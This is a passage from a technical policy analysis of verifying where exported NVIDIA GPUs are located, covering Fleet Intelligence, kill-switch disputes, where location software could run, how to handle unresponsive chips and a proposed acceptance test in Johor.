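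Power readings can reveal when a customer is training a model, which makes them more sensitive than a rough location. CAIS Action Fund makes a good point that companies already monitor power use, so it seems odd to object to sharing a rough location. But the comparison assumes that the operator already shares its power readings with NVIDIA. An operator that monitors its fleet with DCGM on its own network shares nothing with NVIDIA. If it has to adopt Fleet Intelligence to prove its location, it may have to disclose its power readings too. A location check needs only the GPU's identity, the nonce, the signature and the measured time. The agent lets an administrator leave out many other readings, but NVIDIA hasn't made clear whether a neocloud that must use the service may do so.

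The bill's supporters and NVIDIA also describe the government's access differently. CAIS Action Fund says that under the bill, location data would stay with companies, which would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) reports that neoclouds must use NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence so that export officials can audit the chips, which could happen without any suspicion of smuggling. It is unclear whether officials would see only each GPU's identity and location or the telemetry as well. A US court could also order NVIDIA to hand over its records about a data center in Malaysia. An operator whose tenants include a foreign government or a bank would need to tell them about this possible access.

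Some honest companies will accept the disclosure if they get something in return. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval to buy GPUs. He was less happy about the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules. He feared they could end up "vilifying an entire region", because customers who had already passed background checks now faced another round of compliance. He is one seller with an obvious interest in faster approvals, but his answer suggests a reasonable bargain, in which operators disclose more and BIS processes licences faster for those whose GPUs pass.

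### The dispute over backdoors and kill switches

NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring software was optional in December 2025, according to The Standard, but neoclouds outside the United States can no longer decline it. An operator in Johor could reasonably wonder whether NVIDIA or Congress will add other functions to the same management channel.

The Chinese government raised a similar concern before NVIDIA had announced any location software. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a less powerful chip that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. The US government had blocked sales of the H20 in April and allowed them again about two weeks before the meeting, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). The regulator demanded an explanation of the chip's "backdoor safety risks".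 A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal security.

Citing unnamed American AI experts, the regulator said that NVIDIA's chips have "mature tracking and location and remote shutdown technologies", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). The regulator also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for location tracking, apparently referring to the Chip Security Act. China Daily (2025) carried the same claims in a report from Xinhua, the state news agency. In August, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster went further and said that NVIDIA's chips could be shut down remotely through a hardware backdoor, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. The Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, demanded "convincing security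 proofs".

The claim about tracking had some basis in what American politicians were saying. Representative Foster had told Reuters in May 2025 that the technology to track chips was readily available and that much of it was already in NVIDIA's products. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. The claim about remote shutdown had much less support. Foster also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, but Tom's Hardware described this as much harder than locating them, and he was still proposing talks with chip makers about how to do it. The regulator may have mistaken an American proposal for an existing product. None of these reports mentions a test of an H20 that found a shutdown function.

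NVIDIA denied the accusation in an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, saying that its GPUs neither have nor should have such mechanisms. The company argues that a built-in way to disable chips would create a single point of failure, because a hostile government or criminal could gain control of it and use it. NVIDIA's GPUs are used in hospitals and air-traffic control, so the consequences could go well beyond AI companies.

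The post's example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. It protected conversations from eavesdroppers but let the government obtain the keys and listen. Researchers found flaws in the design, and the government abandoned the chip after strong opposition. CAIS Action Fund replies that a location check is quite different because it would need no new hardware, would not be secret and could not read anyone's data.

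CAIS Action Fund has the stronger case on timed replies. A landmark server that requests a signature holds no key that could open a tenant's files or stop a GPU, and it has no shutdown command. An intruder who took over the server could still falsify measurements and perhaps attack the software that receives its messages. The Standard also reported that software experts think NVIDIA could build location verification without weakening the security of its products.

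NVIDIA's post leaves room for location checks. It distinguishes a kill switch from features such as the one that finds a lost phone, and says that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". CAIS Action Fund quotes the sentence in support of location checks but leaves out the word "optional". The omission matters because the Act is meant to bind operators who would rather not take part. NVIDIA has since required neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, so it can no longer defend such measurements as optional features that the user controls. A compulsory measurement still isn't a backdoor, since the operator knows about it and can read the agent's code.

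### How a location check could become a kill switch

In a statement to CNBC, reprinted by Vietnam Star, NVIDIA said the fleet software doesn't allow the company or anyone else to disable chips. This is probably true of the published agent, whose code contains no known command to stop a GPU. Nobody outside NVIDIA can be as confident about the GPU's firmware, because the company hasn't published the source code. A careful Western bank might therefore want the same thing People's Daily asked for.

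A kill switch needs a GPU that will stop working on command or when it lacks permission. A timed reply provides neither ability, but NVIDIA could add both in a firmware update, because its GPUs run firmware that it has signed. The company could already write a version that disables the GPU outside a permitted country, whether or not anyone had set up a location check.

Control over updates protects the operator. Its staff decide when to install new firmware and can try it on a few servers first. If a new version stopped those GPUs from working, they could keep it off the other servers and object strongly.

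A badly designed location check could take that protection away. Once BIS sets a minimum firmware version, the operator has to install newer versions or fail the check. If NVIDIA then put a shutdown function in a required update, the operator would have to accept it or lose its ability to buy chips. If the channel also installed updates automatically, the operator could not refuse. BIS could reduce the danger by requiring only updates that fix a security flaw relevant to the check, and by having an independent laboratory examine each one before the deadline.

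Congress may soon consider a bill that would come close to ordering NVIDIA to build a shutdown function, which the Chip Security Act would not do. Foster plans to introduce this stricter proposal in 2027, and it would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate. Infobae reports that each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting, while ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* describes an active licence as a condition for running the chip at all. The idea goes back to a plan that Foster described to Reuters in May 2025. The Act that followed kept that plan's location checks but dropped the licence requirement, which he now wants to add.

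Neither report gives a technical design. In a simple version, the GPU would send a nonce and its identity to a licensing server. The server would return a signed licence with an expiry date, and the GPU's firmware would check the signature before accepting work. The GPU would need a new licence when the old one expired.

Under such a system, a GPU that stopped replying would get no renewal and become useless to a smuggler, whereas with timed replies alone it would keep working. Foster's proposal is therefore a serious answer to smuggling, provided that the server can tell which GPUs are in China and nobody finds a way around the firmware check.

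An honest operator's GPUs would also stop if they lost contact with the licensing server for too long. Suppose each licence lasted 24 hours, the GPUs renewed at the last moment, and the expiry times were spread evenly over the day. A six-hour server failure would then stop 2,500 of the 10,000 GPUs in Johor, and a full-day failure would stop them all. An attacker could cause the same damage by flooding the server with traffic or cutting the data center's internet connection, without stealing a key or breaking into a machine.

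Longer licences would let GPUs keep running through longer server outages. If each licence lasted 14 days and the GPU renewed it daily, no GPU would stop until the server had been unavailable for about 13 days. But a smuggler could use a stolen GPU for up to 14 days after its last renewal, and could keep using it for longer by bringing it back to a place where it could renew.

The political risk would remain whatever expiry date the licences had. Whoever ran the licensing server could shut down a data center in Malaysia by declining to renew its licences, perhaps during a trade dispute unrelated to smuggling. In 2025 there was little public evidence for the Chinese regulator's complaint about remote shutdown, but the complaint would be fair if GPUs needed the US government's permission to run.

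## Choosing where the location function runs and testing it before use

A timed location check needs far less control over a GPU than a licensing server does. How much control it needs depends on where engineers put the software that answers the landmark server. In Johor, they could put it in the Fleet Intelligence agent, a separate agent, the GPU's firmware, the BMC, or a new device at the site.

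### Five possible placements

The Fleet Intelligence agent would be the quickest choice, because neoclouds outside the United States have to install it anyway. It would pass the landmark server's nonce to the GPU, and the server would time the signed report's return. NVIDIA would have to add a way to start a check from outside, because the agent now runs on its own timer. The drawback is that location replies would share a login, an update path and a data stream with the telemetry.

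A separate agent could do the same job and nothing else. It would receive a nonce, ask the GPU for a signed attestation report and send the report back. It should work on Blackwell GPUs in ordinary mode, and perhaps on Hopper GPUs if tests show that they can supply evidence in that mode. With either agent, a slow or variable signing time could make a GPU fail the location check even if it is where it is reported to be.

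New GPU firmware would solve this by answering distance-bounding challenges inside the chip and signing after the timed exchange. Avellar and Grunewald think chip makers could deliver a location function as a firmware update, with only a limited interface to the rest of the chip. They say each chip would need its own secret key. NVIDIA's GPUs already have one, and the firmware could derive a location key from it, which would be safer than sending a new key to a chip that the operator already has. But no GPU is known to have such firmware, and it isn't clear which generations could receive it as an update.

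*Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), recommends collecting evidence through the BMC when the host's operating system may be hostile. It also warns that doing so means depending on the BMC and its network instead. This suits an honest owner who fears an intruder on the host. In Johor, the operator being checked owns both the host and the BMC, so BIS would gain little from using the BMC.

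A dedicated device would be a sealed box in the data center, owned by BIS or an auditor, with its own key. It would time the GPUs over the local network. Because the messages wouldn't have to travel to Singapore and back, more of the time limit would be left for signing. But the operator could ship the box to Shenzhen with the GPUs, so a landmark server in Singapore would still have to time the box. That is easier than timing a GPU, because engineers can design the box to answer in a fraction of a millisecond.

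In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss a much stronger device, which would enclose each GPU and a secure processor in a case that could destroy the GPU if somebody tampered with it. They estimate that development would take one to two years, and that making the devices and fitting them to existing chips would take another year. Johor would need 10,000 of them, and technicians would have to handle every GPU. An honest operator would also worry that a faulty case could destroy a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars.

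| Placement | Who signs | What is timed | Existing chips that could use it | New authority it needs | What a dishonest operator can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence agent | The GPU | Nonce to signed report | Blackwell and Vera Rubin in ordinary mode | A way for outsiders to start a check | Stop or delay replies, and alter all telemetry |
| Separate agent | The GPU | Nonce to signed report | Blackwell in ordinary mode, possibly others after testing | Permission to request attestation | Stop or delay replies |
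| GPU firmware | The GPU, ideally with a separate location key | Fast answers from inside the chip | None until NVIDIA writes the firmware | New code close to the identity key | Stop or delay replies, or refuse the update |
| BMC | The GPU, if the server supports it | Nonce to signed report, over a slow connection | Depends on the server | A BMC login that may also allow resets | Stop or delay replies, and change BMC settings |
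| Dedicated device | The GPU and the device | GPU to device, and device to landmark server | Any GPU that can sign on request | Space, power and a network port | Move, unplug or tamper with the device |

With any of these placements, the operator can block replies but cannot forge a GPU's signature without its key. The placements differ mostly in timing and in the risk to honest operators. On those grounds, the separate agent is the best place to start, provided a laboratory first measures how long each model of GPU takes to sign. If signing is too slow or too variable, BIS should ask NVIDIA for the firmware. A dedicated device makes sense for sites without an internet connection.

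CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends letting each responsible company choose its own form of location verification during a testing period. BIS could then require the best one or leave the choice open. That seems sensible while even a basic quantity like the signing time is unknown.

### Keeping location separate from management

The Center for AI Safety promises that the software's "sole function would be to confirm a chip's approximate geographic region". Whether this is true depends on how engineers build the software.

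A GPU's reply to a location challenge should carry a signed label that marks it as a location reply. Without the label, an intruder who takes over the landmark server could use the GPU's replies to pose as a cloud provider. If a bank sends the intruder a nonce and asks for proof of a genuine GPU, the intruder can forward the nonce to Johor as a location challenge and give the bank the signed report that comes back. The bank would then trust a GPU that the intruder doesn't have. TEE.fail describes a similar attack that used a report from another computer's GPU.

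The separate agent could prevent this without new firmware. It would join the landmark's nonce to a fixed phrase such as "location check 1", hash the result with SHA-256, and have the GPU sign the hash instead of the nonce. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, the same length as the nonces NVIDIA's service takes. BIS can repeat the calculation to check the reply, but the intruder can't find a challenge whose hash equals the bank's nonce. If NVIDIA writes new firmware, a separate location key would be better, because NVIDIA could revoke it without disrupting the bank's confidential computing.

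Messages should have one fixed format, in which the agent receives 32 bytes and returns one signed report. The agent should discard anything else without reading it. These limits leave an intruder on the landmark server with little to attack.

The landmark server shouldn't be able to open a connection to the data center or send it commands. Instead, the agent can open an outbound connection and keep it open, and the landmark can send nonces over it at random times. The Fleet Intelligence agent isn't a good model here because it includes a small server that can be set to accept requests over the network. By default, only programs on the same machine can reach this server, but NVIDIA's configuration guide describes a setting that changes this, and an example in the guide makes the server listen on every network address the agent has. A location agent shouldn't have this setting, even if it's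 convenient for monitoring.

The location service also needs its own credentials and servers, so that a stolen location credential can't be used to log in to Fleet Intelligence or a BMC. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and the servers that collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest. This would also address the concern that NVIDIA might set a lenient threshold for its own customers.

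Firmware and software updates should reach the operator by a path separate from the location connection. If that connection could install software, an intruder on the landmark server could use it to do the same, and the fixed message format would give no protection. The operator should download each update itself and try it on a few servers first.

BIS needs few records, and most of them only briefly. For example, it could delete records of successful checks after 90 days and keep records of failed ones until it closes the case. The operator should have its own readable log of every challenge and reply, and keep it for at least as long as BIS keeps its records. NVIDIA's agent stores readings on the server for only 24 hours by default, so an operator that discovered an intrusion a week later would find no readings there from when it began.

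### The IETF draft as a worked example

Krishnan and colleagues' draft shows in detail how to put location into signed evidence. Its third revision, dated 13 June 2026, expires on 15 December 2026 unless a newer version replaces it. Because the draft is a work in progress and not an approved standard, a regulation shouldn't require it, but engineers can borrow from it.

The draft relies on a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip found on most server boards. A check goes like this:

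1. The relying party issues a nonce, which reaches the server through the verifier.
2. A program on the server reads its coordinates from a sensor, such as a satellite receiver, and computes a hash of them.
3. The program combines that hash with the nonce, the time, the TPM's public key, an identifier for the sensor and a hash of its own code.
4. The TPM signs a hash of the combination, together with measurements of the software that the server loaded at start-up.
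5. The verifier repeats the calculations, checks the signature and decides whether the coordinates lie inside the approved area.

If someone changes the coordinates afterwards, the signature no longer matches. Nobody can combine last month's location with today's software measurements either.

None of this guarantees that the coordinates are true. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that a TPM will sign false sensor data as well as real data, and they forbid relying on the signature alone as evidence of location. They assume somebody has checked the sensor by other means, for example against a hardware inventory. For their highest level of trust, they suggest authenticated satellite signals, a separate location reading from the mobile network and a search for anomalies. Even with these measures, an operator in Johor could leave the antenna on the roof and move the GPUs elsewhere.

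The TPM is also on the server board, while the GPUs are separate parts. If someone removed all eight GPUs and left the server in Johor, it could still pass every step. The draft would need GPU attestation and timing before BIS could use it. Krishnan and colleagues leave timing to later documents and warn about relayed messages. Their public sample code runs on the host, so it doesn't demonstrate the BMC design they recommend for hostile hosts. The code also lists a configuration file as a fallback for its location sensors. That might be useful in a demonstration, but it wouldn't protect against a dishonest administrator.

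The draft's format for results is worth copying because it requires separate findings on the platform, the program that collected the evidence, the location, the period covered and the level of trust. BIS could similarly report each GPU's identity, firmware, distance bound and last successful check separately, so that an auditor would be less likely to mistake a firmware check for a location check.

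Its audit log is also useful. Each entry includes a hash that depends on all the earlier entries, so nobody can delete or alter an old one without breaking the chain. The draft also suggests computing each new nonce from a secret and the state of this chain. This is unsafe for timing, because an operator who stole the secret and could read the log could work out the next nonce in advance. The operator could then have a GPU in Shenzhen sign that nonce and keep the answer on a computer in Johor, ready to send within a millisecond. A location check should keep the chained log but use truly random nonces.

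### GPUs that don't answer

A missing reply doesn't show where a GPU is. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that when a slow reply can't rule out a restricted location, regulators could assume the GPU is there. If regulators applied that rule from the first day to every GPU that didn't reply, they would treat each power cut as smuggling. BIS can respond less severely with deadlines, declared exemptions and physical inspection, each suited to a different kind of non-response.

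A deadline is the simplest option. Under the 14-day limit suggested for Johor, the operator would not have to explain why a GPU briefly stopped responding. But a deadline is too strict for a long repair and useless for a GPU that can never respond.

An exemption would let the operator declare that a particular GPU is under repair, but without a limit, the operator could declare all 400 missing GPUs broken. The US supercomputing center's replacement rate implies about 45 failures a year in Johor. If each failure put a whole eight-GPU server out of use for 30 days, about 30 GPUs would be under repair on a typical day. BIS could allow 50 exemptions at once, each lasting at most 30 days. Every exemption should end with a successful check or with the operator handing over the chip. Otherwise, the operator could permanently hide a few GPUs within the limit.

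Physical inspection works on GPUs that can't answer over the internet, and it can catch tricks that timing measurements miss. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then confirming with a signature from the running chip. An inspector should disconnect the server from all its networks before asking for the signature. Unless somebody has copied the key or hidden a radio link, a genuine reply must then come from inside the server, so a server that forwarded the request to Shenzhen would fail the test.

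The inspector also has to choose the 75 GPUs individually, rather than save time by testing all eight GPUs in each of ten servers. If the 400 missing GPUs came from 50 complete servers, ten servers chosen at random would include at least one of those 50 only about 34 per cent of the time. The inspector would need to test 72 servers to reach 95 per cent, which would take 12 hours at ten minutes per server.

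| Why the GPU is silent | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|
| Switched off, or behind a faulty line | 14-day limit with no explanation needed |
| Under repair | Exemption of up to 30 days, ending with a successful check or a handover |
| Rented in confidential-computing mode | A check whenever the GPU resets between tenants, and an inspection if one tenant stays for months |
| Isolated from the internet | A dedicated device, or unannounced inspections |
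| Being moved or in storage | A declared move, with a date by which the GPU must answer from the new site |
| Never enrolled | A deadline that starts at export, followed by a return request or inspection |

Some operators isolate a data center from the internet to protect valuable models. O'Gara and colleagues list such isolation as an open problem for timed checks. The Center for AI Safety points out that the Chip Security Act's option of periodic on-site audits would cover these sites. The Fleet Intelligence agent has an offline mode that writes readings to files, which someone could carry out of the building, but no GPU signs those readings and no landmark server times them.

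Audits of an isolated site have to be frequent as well as unannounced. With an average of four random inspections a year, GPUs that were away for 60 days would go undetected about 52 per cent of the time. With 12 a year, the figure falls to 14 per cent. Cameras could monitor the racks between visits. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another, which would record any attempt to tamper with it.

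Krishnan and colleagues would let a verifier issue longer-lived results, which they call leases, for sites that are online only part of the time. This is convenient for the operator, but a 60-day lease gives a smuggler 60 days to move the GPUs before the next check. BIS should grant long leases only where cameras or seals protect the GPUs.

Chips in storage or in transit can't respond either. Companies used to have employees follow shipments and account for every sealed crate, which was expensive, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. Setting a deadline for the first response, perhaps 60 days after export, would cost far less. Honest operators sometimes have to move chips at short notice. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that in April 2026 the landlord of Megaspeed's data center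 in Malaysia ended its contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer. That would power about 34,000 GPUs, assuming two kilowatts for each GPU and its share of the cooling. A location rule with no procedure for declaring moves would have set off thousands of alarms at once.

GPUs that were never enrolled are the easiest to overlook, because they never appear on a dashboard and so are never noticed as missing. Tom's Hardware reported in November that NVIDIA had made enrollment a condition for Southeast Asian companies seeking official partner status, while it remained voluntary for others. Infobae notes that nobody yet knows which generations of chips the wider requirement of 30 November covers, and resellers still appear to be exempt. CSET proposes making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip changes hands. That organisation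 could track the time since each chip's recorded export and ask about any GPU that had never responded.

Experts disagree about how effective return requests are. Avellar and Grunewald rate them as highly effective. CSET judged each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and found timed checks more robust than inspections by mail. That ranking hardly matters for a GPU that can't answer, because its response can't be timed. BIS could request the return of unresponsive chips if there were only a few, and send an inspector if there were too many to ship.

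### An acceptance test for Johor

Before BIS relies on the check, an independent laboratory should try to make it fail. The test below uses 80 GPUs in ten servers, with eight servers in Johor, one in Singapore and one in Manila. Manila is about 2,400 kilometres from Singapore, so it can serve as a legal stand-in for a site in China. Two landmark servers in Singapore time the replies. They subtract the fastest signing time from each reply time and allow up to ten milliseconds for the remainder.

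A test from Manila alone would be too easy, because ordinary internet traffic from there is much slower than the physical minimum. The laboratory should therefore also connect a GPU beside the landmark server through a device that adds exactly 13.3 milliseconds, the delay of the fastest possible link from Hainan, at the speed of light in a vacuum. The testers should also run the GPU at its highest clock speed, in case it then signs faster than BIS assumed. An error of more than 3.3 milliseconds in the signing time would let this GPU pass.

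All the numbers in the right-hand column are illustrative.

| Test | What the testers do | Illustrative pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Known places | Check all 80 GPUs several times a day for 14 days | Every working GPU in Johor and Singapore passes at least once, 95 per cent of their attempts succeed, and no GPU in Manila passes |
| Fastest possible link | Time 30,000 replies through the delay device | No reply passes |
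| Landmark fault | Make one landmark's clock report times that are 20 ms too short, then disconnect that landmark for a day | No GPU in Manila passes, the service reports the disagreement within an hour, and the disconnection counts against nobody |
| Service outage | Block NVIDIA's manifests and revocation service for 72 hours | Results read "not checked", no GPU is marked as a violation, and normal checks resume within 24 hours |
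| Revoked certificate | Have NVIDIA revoke one test GPU's certificate, then replay an older "good" answer | The service rejects that GPU within 24 hours and continues to accept the other 79 |
| Agent on another host | Copy the agent and its credentials to a laptop in Johor, then have the laptop forward challenges to Manila | None of 1,000 attempts passes |
| Location credential used for management | Try it on the BMC, Fleet Intelligence and the update server, and send the agent a million malformed messages | Every system refuses, no setting changes, and the operator's log shows the attempts within five minutes |
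| Unexplained silence | Switch off one server in Johor without notice | The service opens a case on day 15 and not earlier |

If none of the 30,000 replies passes, the laboratory can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 10,000 would pass under the same conditions. If each signature took 100 milliseconds, this part of the test would take less than an hour. Even one pass would mean that the clock, the assumed signing time or the software was wrong, and the laboratory should find the cause before continuing.

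To catch the landmark fault, the service has to require a pass from both servers. Over a direct fibre line, a reply from Manila takes at least 24 milliseconds. If one landmark's clock under-reported by 20 milliseconds, that reply could appear to take only four, well inside the limit. The second landmark would still measure the true time. O'Gara and colleagues list attacks on landmarks' clocks among the threats to timed checks, along with floods of traffic that put landmarks out of action.

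An outage can be hard to interpret because an operator can block its own connection and blame NVIDIA. BIS should excuse failures only if machines elsewhere also lost contact with the service. During the test, the laboratory can check this by blocking access to NVIDIA's servers only from Johor and confirming that the 14-day clock keeps running.

As part of the test with the copied agent, technicians should also move a working GPU from one server in Johor to another and confirm that it still passes, because the check is meant to identify the chip regardless of which server it is in. If the GPU fails, the service has tied the GPU's identity to the host.

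A wrong pass or a successful management command should stop the project until engineers have fixed the cause. If there are too many false alarms, engineers need only make a correction and run a second trial. The laboratory should repeat the fast-link test for every GPU model, and again after each firmware update that could change the signing time.
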